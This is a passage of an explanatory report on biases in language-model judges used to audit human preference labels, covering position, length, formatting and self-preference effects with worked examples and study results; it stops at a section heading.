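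The difference between the two benchmarks is independent evidence for the effect. GPT-4.1 mini changed its verdict when the answers were swapped on 8.7% of RewardBench pairs and 28.3% of JudgeBench pairs. One answer in each JudgeBench pair is wrong, but flipping seems to depend on how much difference in quality the judge can see. GPT-6 Astra, which can usually tell which answer is right, rarely flips.

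### What the order does to an audit

Datasets may store the human's choice first. Norman and colleagues point out that RewardBench does, so they shuffled the answers before testing. If an auditor keeps the stored order, a judge that favours the first answer tends to confirm the label even when it is wrong, and one that favours the second tends to object even when the label is right. Judging by its JudgeBench results, Gemini 3 Flash would object to 29% of correct labels if the human's choice always came first, but 10% if it always came second.

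A small model shows how this works. Suppose answer A is slightly better than answer B, and the judge chooses as follows:

P(judge picks A) = σ(d + b) when A comes first

P(judge picks A) = σ(d − b) when A comes second

*DIAL* (2026) treats display order as an extra term in a Bradley–Terry model. In a simple model of this kind, the log-odds that the judge picks A are d + b when A comes first and d − b when A comes second, where d is A's quality advantage over B and b is the advantage of being shown first. With d = 0.4 and b = 0.8, the judge picks A 77% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second.

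If the human correctly chose A, the judge picks B, and so disagrees with the label, 23% of the time in one order and 60% in the other. If the auditor runs the judge once in a random order, the judge therefore disagrees 41.5% of the time. If the auditor counts a disagreement only when it occurs in both orders, the rate falls to 0.23 × 0.60, or about 14%.

If the human wrongly chose B, the judge is correct to object. It objects 58.5% of the time when called once with the answers in random order, but it objects in both orders only 0.77 × 0.40, or about 31%, of the time. The swap test, which flags a label only when the judge objects in both orders, makes flags more precise but misses more errors.

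The table applies these rates to 1,000 such pairs, 100 of them with wrong labels.

| How the auditor asks | Correct labels flagged (of 900) | Wrong labels flagged (of 100) | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's choice always first | 208 | 40 | 16% |
| Human's choice always second | 539 | 77 | 12% |
| One call, random order | 374 | 58 | 14% |
| Objection required in both orders | 125 | 31 | 20% |

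The same judge would raise about 250 or about 620 objections, depending only on the order in which the two answers are stored. Precision is low throughout because all the pairs are close. Even with no position bias, a single call would flag 40% of the correct labels.

The swap test works much better when the gap is clear. With d = 2 and the same bias, requiring an objection in both orders raises flag precision from 40% to 86%, but missed errors rise from 14 to 28. On 200 pairs in which neither answer is better, the test also cuts the roughly 100 chance objections to about 43.

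### When the two calls are not independent

These calculations assume that the two calls are independent, but in practice some pairs mislead a judge in either order. When Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 pairs in the same order, no verdict changed. For their judges, then, a figure such as 77% must describe a share of similar pairs, not the chance of a different verdict when the same pair is repeated. If the two verdicts in the example were as closely linked as possible, the swap test would flag 23% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones. A single call with the human's choice always first would flag the same percentages.

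In Li and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on 24% of JudgeBench pairs when the correct answer came first and 43% when it came second. If these errors were independent, it would have been wrong in both orders on about 10% of pairs, but it was wrong in both on 19%.

The next table uses the same results to estimate what the swap test would do in an audit, treating JudgeBench's answer key as the correct preference.

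| Judge | Correct labels flagged: one call → both orders | Wrong labels flagged: one call → both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.7% → 6.3% | 93.3% → 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% → 4.6% | 89.0% → 82.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.4% → 7.1% | 80.6% → 68.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.6% → 19.4% | 66.4% → 52.3% |

If 10% of the labels were wrong, the swap test would raise the share of Gemini 3 Flash's flags that are correct from 32% to 52%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 61% to 62%. Most of GPT-6 Astra's few errors occur in both orders, so reversing the answers can't reveal them. A company that can afford a judge this accurate gains little from a second call, at least on questions with objective answers.

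### Comparing the remedies

Randomising the order needs no extra calls to the judge and prevents the human's choice from always appearing in the position the judge favours. But each verdict still depends on an arbitrary order, so many errors remain, though they no longer all favour the human's choice.

Requiring an objection in both orders removes many of the false flags that depend on order. The auditor has to repeat only the pairs on which the first call objected, which in the example with close pairs means about 430 extra calls instead of 1,000. For open models, Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict flips from the model's internal activations just before its verdict. On JudgeBench, it ranked a pair that flipped above one that didn't 62% to 85% of the time. The classifier could help auditors choose which pairs to repeat, though they did not test how many calls it would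 save.

Soumik used a similar rule that turned inconsistent verdicts into ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels rose by 4.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Some of the gain may also come from matching human labels that were ties, which wouldn't help an audit of labels that don't include ties.

Averaging suits judges that report probabilities. In the example, the judge gives A a probability of 77% in one order and 40% in the other, so the average is 58.5% and A wins. In this model, the average always favours the answer with the higher perceived quality, however large b is. If the judge reported its probabilities accurately, averaging would catch every wrong label in the example without flagging a correct one.

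Real gains are much smaller, because the judge can also be wrong about quality. Of the 18 judges that Li and colleagues tested, only Gemini 3 Flash improved significantly, by 6.1 points on 270 JudgeBench pairs. GPT-6 Astra gained 0.2 points across all 1,850 pairs. Averaging can lower accuracy if position bias was masking a preference for longer answers. It also produces a verdict on pairs where the judge contradicted itself. The averaged probability for those pairs will often be close to 50%, which the auditor can treat as a sign that the verdict is unreliable.

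Scoring each answer separately removes the order, but it requires a consistent scale, and the scores can still reflect the wrong qualities. For example, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 was right on 94.0% of RewardBench pairs, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's 92.5%, but on only 71.1% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6 Astra. In Li and colleagues' test of pairs in which the worse answer was more elaborately written, Skywork-Reward-V2 was right 70.6% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 90.1%.

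## Do judges favour longer and more polished answers?

A judge that always chose the longer answer would pass every swap test, because swapping two answers doesn't change their lengths. To detect that kind of preference, an auditor has to compare answers that differ in length or style but not in quality.

Verbosity bias is a tendency to prefer the longer answer when its extra words don't make it better under the guideline. If a judge prefers a longer answer because it includes a step the shorter one leaves out, the judge is rewarding completeness, which the company usually wants. Style bias is a tendency to prefer an answer for how it looks or sounds, such as for its headings, bullet points or confident tone, when its content is no better.

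Human raters have the same tendencies. A judge with the same bias as a rater will agree when the rater wrongly picks a padded answer, so the audit will miss the error. It will also tend to wrongly flag the label when the rater correctly picks the concise answer.

### Length in human labels

Longer answers win somewhat more often in most human preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found this effect to be consistent but modest. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in Indian languages, language-model judges chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the two differed by 40 to 100 words, and people did so slightly more often.

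People seem to prefer longer answers only up to a point. In *Cheems*, the human raters and GPT-4o both leaned towards the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate, but the raters began to prefer the shorter one when the difference became too large. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found no such limit for GPT-4, which almost always preferred the longer of two creative answers once the gap was wide enough. If both patterns hold in one dataset, a judge will disagree with the human labels most often on the pairs with the most unequal lengths.

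Longer answers are often better, so none of these rates measures bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people tend to rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and that some users ask for detail. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research that split a model's win rate into a part that depends on length and a part that doesn't, and concluded that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. An unbiased judge would therefore choose the longer answer more than half the time on many datasets.

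### Separating length from quality

Researchers can isolate verbosity bias by padding an answer with words that add no content and asking the judge to compare it with the original. The right verdict is a tie, so a steady preference for the padded version shows the bias. In a truncation test, researchers cut off part of a complete answer, and a good judge should prefer the complete version. A judge that penalised all long answers would do well on the padding test but fail the truncation test.

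Researchers can also adjust for length statistically. AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language-model judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, had a well-known weakness: a model could raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) explains. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is:

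P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ(m + q + c × length difference)

Here m is the model, q is the instruction and c is how much the judge rewards extra length. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

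*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the estimate is reliable only if each model has written both long and short answers. AlpacaEval doesn't check this. The method is also of limited use for an audit because it corrects a model's average win rate, whereas an auditor needs to know whether length caused a particular objection. It can't distinguish padding from useful detail either, since both make an answer longer.

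### A test of padding and formatting

Soumik tested both padding and truncation on the same five judges he tested for position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, then expanded them from an average of 64 words to 178 by elaborating without adding new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 is neutral and +1 means the judge always chose the longer answer. For the truncation test, he cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length.

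The style bias test used 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (with headings, bullets and bold type) and the other in plain prose. The judges saw each pair in both orders. A style bias score of +1 means that the judge always chose markdown.

| Judge | Padding, minimal prompt | Padding, step-by-step prompt | Padding, combined method | Chose complete over truncated answer | Markdown, minimal prompt |
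|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% | +0.68 |

With the minimal prompt, three judges rewarded padding. Soumik concludes that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalise filler, but the evidence is weak. Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one in 50 pairs, which could easily be chance. In 16 of the pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so those pairs don't test padding. The truncation results show more clearly that all five judges could recognise a complete answer when the longer answer was also the better one.

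He compared nine ways of running the judges, including a rubric with five criteria, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, a swap test, and a combination of all three. None reduced verbosity bias in every judge. The combined method worsened or created it in four of the five judges. It also raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. A company that picks its prompt by agreement with human labels could therefore choose one that gives the judge a stronger bias towards padding. If the labels favour longer answers, sharing that bias may even increase a judge's agreement with them.

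Style bias was larger than verbosity bias in four of the five judges. Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in each of 30 pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% for Claude and 53% for GPT-4o. Two people are a small sample, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. But even 70%, the top of the margin of error for people's preference, is far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate.

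The preference also depended on the subject. Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions but had no preference in creative writing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered its overall markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49, while the combined method raised it to 0.73. Soumik recommends putting both answers in the same format before judging. This is easy to do, but if the guideline tells raters to reward clear formatting, the judge could no longer take it into account. His test covered only markdown, so it gives no evidence about a confident tone.

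The strongest judges seem harder to mislead. In Li and colleagues' test with more elaborate wrong answers, a small judge's accuracy fell by 8.8 points, from 85.4% to 76.6%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by 1.7 points.

### When the attractive answer is the wrong one

The adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, consists of pairs of answers in which the better-looking one is worse. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges with publicly available weights on LLMBar. The judges' median accuracy was 89% on the easy pairs, but on the adversarial pairs they matched the human labels 48.3% of the time, and 72% of them did worse than chance.

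Averaging over both answer orders lowered the figure to 45.6%, because position bias had partly hidden the preference for length. A rule that always chose the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time.

Mukherjee and Sitaram then asked whether the judges lacked the information to choose correctly or had it but didn't use it. As a model processes a pair of answers, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Without changing the judge, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the human label from the judge's activations. The probe matched the human label on 84.6% of the pairs it hadn't been trained on.

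The obvious objection is that the probe had only learned to prefer short answers, which works well on this benchmark. The researchers tested this in two ways:

- They removed whatever nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, could explain. The probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%. With randomly shuffled labels it was 50.7%, about chance.
- They kept only a subset of pairs balanced for length. A probe reached 68.4% there, while the judges' order-averaged verdicts reached 48.2%.

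Much of the 84.6% therefore came from surface features, but not all of it. The judges' activations contained some information about which answer was better even when their verdicts were wrong, though Mukherjee and Sitaram do not claim that the judges used this information. They also found a pattern in the activations that tracks length. Removing it eliminated the length bias but did not change the judges' agreement with human labels.

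Six judges on four benchmarks were right 56.8% of the time with a single verdict, 60.0% after averaging over both answer orders, and 61.7% with a prompt that told them to ignore length and position. A small probe trained on 256 human labels did better than these simpler remedies, reaching 68.2%.

### Where the probe adds nothing

Mukherjee and Sitaram also propose using a surface-confound score to predict whether a probe will help. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the human label from only the lengths of the two answers. A score near 50% means that length does not help predict the label. The table compares this score with the judges' order-averaged accuracy and the accuracy of the small probe, which uses one number from each layer.

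| Benchmark | Length alone (surface-confound score) | Order-averaged verdict | Small probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 86.8% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 62.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 56.3% |

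The probe tends to improve more on a judge's single verdict when the score is higher (a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks). Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when the score is above about 75%, though they expect that this threshold will need rechecking on new data. The probe also gave no advantage on two Indian-language datasets where the judges scored one answer at a time, so differences in length could not affect a comparison.

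The datasets most like the ones companies audit, Chatbot Arena, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, are near the bottom of the table. On these, the probe was between 1.4 points better and 1.9 points worse than averaging over both orders. Its large gains come from benchmarks where length strongly predicts the right answer.

Using a probe in an audit is also difficult because it learns from human labels, which are what the audit is meant to check. If raters had favoured padding, the surface-confound score would be high and the probe would learn to favour padding too. A company would need to train the probe on labels that careful reviewers had checked, taken from the same kind of data as the labels being audited. When Mukherjee and Sitaram applied a probe trained on LLMBar to RewardBench 2 without retraining it, it did 29 points worse than the judges' own verdicts.

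The table also gives reason to doubt one reassuring result. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 of their judges. They conclude that verbosity bias has shrunk greatly since 2023, but warn that they used only one prompt. Yet length alone predicts 62% of the human labels on MT-Bench, and their judges matched 79% to 85% of the labels that weren't ties. Verdicts that agree so often with these labels should also correlate noticeably with length. Until someone explains the discrepancy, an auditor shouldn't assume that a recent judge is free of the bias.

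### How an audit can teach a model to write more

A judge that favours length will object more often when the human chose the shorter answer. In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, the raters chose the longer answer in 600 and the shorter in 400. The judge objects to 64 of the 600 labels (11%) and 105 of the 400 (26%). Reversing every disputed label raises the number of pairs won by the longer answer from 600 to 641 (600 − 64 + 105).

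Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a reward model given only which answer was longer would learn from the original labels to score the longer answer 0.41 points higher, because σ(0.41) is about 60%. After the overrides, the gap would be 0.58 points, over 40% larger. A real reward model also uses the content, but length can still decide which answer scores higher when the content does little to separate them.

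According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier research found that RLHF dramatically amplifies even a slight bias towards longer answers in the preference data. The same paper reports that balancing the lengths in the data lowered reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people do want the longer answer. *BA-DPO* (2026) notes that correcting for length alone can leave a preference for certain formats in place.

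A model can also favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on maths problems in which either the correct or the incorrect solution was wordy. A model built on DeBERTa was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the figures were 56.2% and 81.2%. An auditor who assumed that every model favours longer answers would adjust the second model's scores in the wrong direction.

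To test the effect of bad labels directly, Mukherjee and Sitaram had a judge and a probe each label the same LLMBar pairs, then trained a small language model on each set of labels. On 80 new pairs, the model trained on the judge's verdicts preferred the right answer 46.3% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the probe's labels and 82.5% for human labels. The judge's verdicts were clearly harmful as training data. But the probe's labels may have taught the model little more than to prefer shorter answers, since always choosing the shorter answer scores about 80% on this benchmark.

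### Comparing objections to short and long choices

The simplest diagnostic is to compare how often the judge disagrees with the human when the human chose the longer answer and when the human chose the shorter one. In the invented dataset, the judge disagreed with 11% of the choices of longer answers and 26% of the choices of shorter ones. This could mean that the judge favours length, or that the raters skimmed the long answers, missed useful content, and wrongly chose the shorter answer more often.

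To find out which, the auditor draws a random sample of objections from each group and has people adjudicate them without seeing the label or the judge's verdict. The table shows what these reviewers would find if they reviewed every objection.

| | Human chose the longer answer (600) | Human chose the shorter answer (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | 64 | 105 |
| Correct objections if the judge favours length | 37 (58%) | 33 (31%) |
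| Correct objections if raters skimmed long answers | 36 (56%) | 90 (86%) |

The judge's objections are the same in both cases, but overriding the disputed labels has opposite effects. If the judge favours length, 100 of the original labels are wrong, and overriding every disputed label raises the number to 129. If the raters skimmed, 140 are wrong, and overriding lowers the number to 57. A sample of 50 objections from the shorter-choice group would be enough to tell 31% from 86%, since the margin of error is at most about 13 points.

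An auditor can't prove that the judge is biased from flag precision alone, because precision also depends on how many labels in each group are wrong. The auditor needs to compare false-flag rates, which requires also adjudicating some pairs the judge did not object to. In the example, a judge that favours length flags 5% of correct labels when the human chose the longer answer and 20% when the human chose the shorter one. If the raters skimmed, both rates are 5%.

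Differences between tasks can still distort the comparison. Raters may choose short answers more often on tasks such as code or arithmetic, where the judge is weak for other reasons, so the auditor should compare the groups within each type of task. The adjudicators may also distort it if they favour long answers themselves. Hiding the label and the verdict from them doesn't hide the length, so they need a guideline on when extra detail is worth having. The auditor can run the same check on formatting by splitting the labels by whether the human chose the more heavily formatted answer.

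## Do judges favour their own writing?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose text it wrote when that text is no better than the alternative. Family preference is the same tendency towards text from a related model, such as a smaller version from the same developer. Both can distort an audit because a developer may collect labels on its own models' answers and then use another of its models as the judge.

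A judge that picks its own answers 80% of the time may do so because they are better 80% of the time, so researchers need a separate measure of quality to tell whether it is biased. Human labels provide one, but they are expensive and reflect the raters' tastes. A program can check whether code works, but not whether an apology sounds sincere. Other judges can score anything, but they may share the biases of the judge being tested.

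### Do judges recognise their own text?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with others, choosing the better one and, in a separate test, the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When two of the models compared their own summaries with each other's, the rates at which they chose their own added up to more than 100%, so at least one favoured its own.

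Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, and self-preference rose and fell roughly in line with recognition. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but the researchers say the correlation doesn't prove it.

### Votes for other models' mistakes

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it finds the question hard, in which case it might also have chosen another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by having a judge compare its own wrong answer with a better one, then compare another model's wrong answer with the same better one. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

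On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% probability of being the better answer. It gave other models' wrong answers 35.2%, so almost none of its apparent self-preference depended on who wrote the answer. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 65.4% and 42.1%, a real self-preference of 23 percentage points.

Across 37,448 comparisons, judges' difficulty with the questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. In a repeat of the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own. However, most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones tended to show more self-preference after the correction for difficulty.

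The 89.6% doesn't mean the judges were right to choose those answers. Any wrong choices among them would still produce false flags in an audit, but they don't systematically favour the judge's own answers. If the substitute answer came from a model related to the judge, the subtraction would also remove any preference for the judge's model family, which an auditor would want to know about.

### Recent judges on code

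Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models write programs for 177 problems and then judge whether the programs would pass automatic tests. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failing programs by the rate for failing programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The last column shows the ratio for the same model's programs when all five judges in the table decided by majority vote.

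| Judge | Its own programs | Programs from its family | Its own programs, judged by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 | 0.95 |

GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time overall, so its ratio of 20 doesn't necessarily mean it made many errors. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own would have the same ratio.

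A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs that were similarly hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest of four difficulty bands but still between 7 and 15 in the other three. The ratio for GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 in the hardest band. A model that misreads a problem when writing code may also misread it when judging, so these ratios may partly reflect the same misunderstanding repeated.

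Only 2 of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1 on simple instructions such as "no commas". On these tasks, the open models showed much more self-preference when they compared two answers, which is the usual format for auditing preference labels, than when they checked one answer at a time.

### Answers of equal quality

Most preference labels concern answers that no program can check. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models answer 100 everyday prompts, then had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of 10. It treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Three human experts agreed with this classification on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs.

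Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs in both orders. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs. Its baseline, the rate at which it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own, was 43.4%, so its self-preference was about 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 23 points less often than the baseline. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

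Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for style or length. But the baseline covers both answers in each pair, so it mainly measures how consistently a judge chooses. A judge that both prefers and writes long answers would still appear to favour its own. For an audit, the cause matters less than the result, because the judge would wrongly flag the same labels either way.

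Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own work on code but not on everyday prompts, so a company has to measure self-preference on its own data, as it does with position bias.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models choose story elements from the same fixed list of 200 sentences, so a judge couldn't recognise its own wording. Each model chose 20 elements and repeated the task 30 times. The same ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7.

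When selections had no authorship labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best, so much of this preference reflected their quality. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

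The judges were then told that some selections were "your own selection" and others were the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made them. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, and all ten judges showed this difference. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. The true author made no significant difference to the scores.

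Chae and colleagues repeated the label test on research proposals and found a smaller effect, about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its novelty score but slightly lowered its feasibility score. In both tests, judges scored one item at a time, so the effect could be larger or smaller when they choose between two answers.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from another developer if that model learned from the judge's writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small "student" models on each set of answers, then had the original three models judge contests between the students.

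They scored each judge by taking the win rate it gave its own student, subtracting the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, and dividing the result by that average. For example, if two students are equally good but each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, each student gets 60% from its own judge and 40% from the other. The average is 50%, so each judge's score is 20%.

On a benchmark of hard questions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 28.7% with one student model and 37.1% with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. Leakage therefore doesn't affect every pair of judges, although two judges with similar preferences would score near zero even if both were biased. The score compares judges only with each other, so it can't show which one is closer to human opinion.

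Leakage was stronger when the student model was smaller and when judge-written text made up more of its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues identify three ways a judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data: they can be the same model, they can belong to the same family, or one can have learned from the other. The last is the hardest for an auditor to check, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

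### Which labels get wrongly flagged?

Suppose a user asks why a spreadsheet formula fails. The developer's model gives a neat, confident answer that misses the cause, while an outside model correctly identifies a misplaced bracket. The rater correctly chooses the outside model's answer. A judge from the same family as the developer's model may prefer the neat answer and wrongly flag the rater's label as an error. If the rater had wrongly chosen the neat answer, the same bias could make the judge miss the error.

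A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with one answer from the developer's model and one from an outside model. Each model gives the better answer in half of the pairs, and 10% of the labels in each half are wrong. A judge from the same family as the developer's model picks the better answer 90% of the time when the developer's model wrote it, but 70% of the time when the outside model did.

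| | Rater chose the developer's answer (500) | Rater chose the outside answer (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels flagged (of 450) | 45 | 135 |
| Wrong labels flagged (of 50) | 35 | 45 |
| Flag precision | 44% | 25% |

Overriding all 260 disputed labels would raise wins for the developer's model from 500 to 600 and wrong labels from 100 to 200. A reward model trained on the resulting labels could learn to favour the developer's existing style.

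An unbiased judge that was right 80% of the time on every pair would also raise 260 objections, 80 of them correct. Its agreement rate and overall flag precision would match the biased judge's, but its objections would split evenly between the two columns. An auditor can look for this bias by recording who wrote each answer, hiding this from the judge, and comparing false-flag rates for the two groups, as they would for long and short answers.

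If the same model wrote both answers, self-preference has little effect. The risk is greatest when a developer compares its model with a competitor's.

### When the rater also used a language model

Agreement between a judge and a rater is evidence that a label is right only if they reached their verdicts independently. But raters may ask a language model which answer is better and copy its choice. Company bans on this are hard to enforce when the label is a single click, because there is no writing to inspect.

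Suppose the unbiased judge above audits 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong. It agrees with 740 labels and misses 20 errors. Now suppose raters had copied the judge's verdicts on 300 of the pairs, and the judge gives the same verdicts in the audit. The judge is right 80% of the time, so 60 of the copied labels are wrong, and it flags none of them. Among the other 700 labels, 70 are wrong and the judge misses 14.

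Agreement rises from 74% to about 82%, even though wrong labels increase from 100 to 130 and missed errors from 20 to 74. Flag precision stays at 31%, so checking only the flagged labels wouldn't reveal the problem. Checking a random sample of accepted labels could expose it, provided the people doing so don't use language models themselves. A judge unrelated to the raters' assistant would also help, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes.

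### Reducing the bias

An auditor can easily hide authorship by removing model names and any wording that identifies an answer as the judge's own. This prevents the effect Chae and colleagues measured, but the writing style may still identify the author. In the tests by Pombal and colleagues, nine open models had an average ratio of 1.88 on programs they identified as their own and 0.72 on their own programs that they failed to identify. Recognition may not be the cause, because a judge might label code as its own when the code looks good.

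Paraphrasing both answers could hide their style, but the evidence for it is weaker. Chae and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite all the research proposals in a uniform style, and the authorship labels still changed the scores. They had matched the proposals by the judges' earlier scores, so the experiment can't show whether rewriting reduces self-preference. Paraphrasing may also remove the tone or formatting that the rater was asked to consider.

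Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took a majority vote. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Asking judges to reason step by step was less reliable and sometimes increased the bias slightly. Roytburg and colleagues also found that its effects were inconsistent.

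A judge from another family removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it should be unrelated to both models that wrote the answers. If it belongs to the competitor's family, the bias may reverse. An unrelated judge may also be less accurate. In the example, one that was right 75% of the time would raise 225 false flags instead of 180, but they would no longer favour the developer's model.

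Using a panel of judges from different model families reduces dependence on any one family. The five-family panel cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18, but the panel was still about four times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. On the simpler instructions, none of the individual reductions was statistically significant. Judges from different families also make some of the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the panel shares.

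## How much does the wording of the judge's instructions matter?

Two auditors can give the same labels to the same judge and get different objections because they worded the instructions differently. An auditor can change a prompt in four ways, only some of which should change the judge's verdict.

| Change to the prompt | Example | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Must not" becomes "is prohibited from" | No |
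| Criteria | The auditor drops a rule, or lists the rules in another order | Only if the dropped rule decided the pair |
| Output format | The judge scores each answer instead of choosing one, or may now declare a tie | Only to a tie, on close pairs |
| Context | The prompt now includes a reference answer or the human label | Yes if it adds facts, but not because of the label, which the audit is meant to check |

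### Reversing the criteria

If a judge follows its criteria, reversing a criterion should reverse the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria from clinicians. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether an answer met one criterion. Another model then rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, and the judge graded the same answer again. Its verdict reversed for only 16.8% of answers from the model Gemma and 32.2% of those from Llama.

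The researchers also kept the criterion fixed and compared an answer meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it. The verdict reversed in 37.7% of 493 cases. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and the test answers. The researchers checked these by hand, but some of the failures may still come from flawed items. Qwen2.5-7B is far weaker than current leading models.

A judge that barely responds to its criteria will dispute human labels based on its built-in preferences, even if the company includes the raters' guideline in the prompt. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which models often did this. A company can test its judge by reversing one criterion on a few dozen pairs where that criterion should decide the verdict, then counting how many verdicts change.

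### Paraphrases and identical repeats

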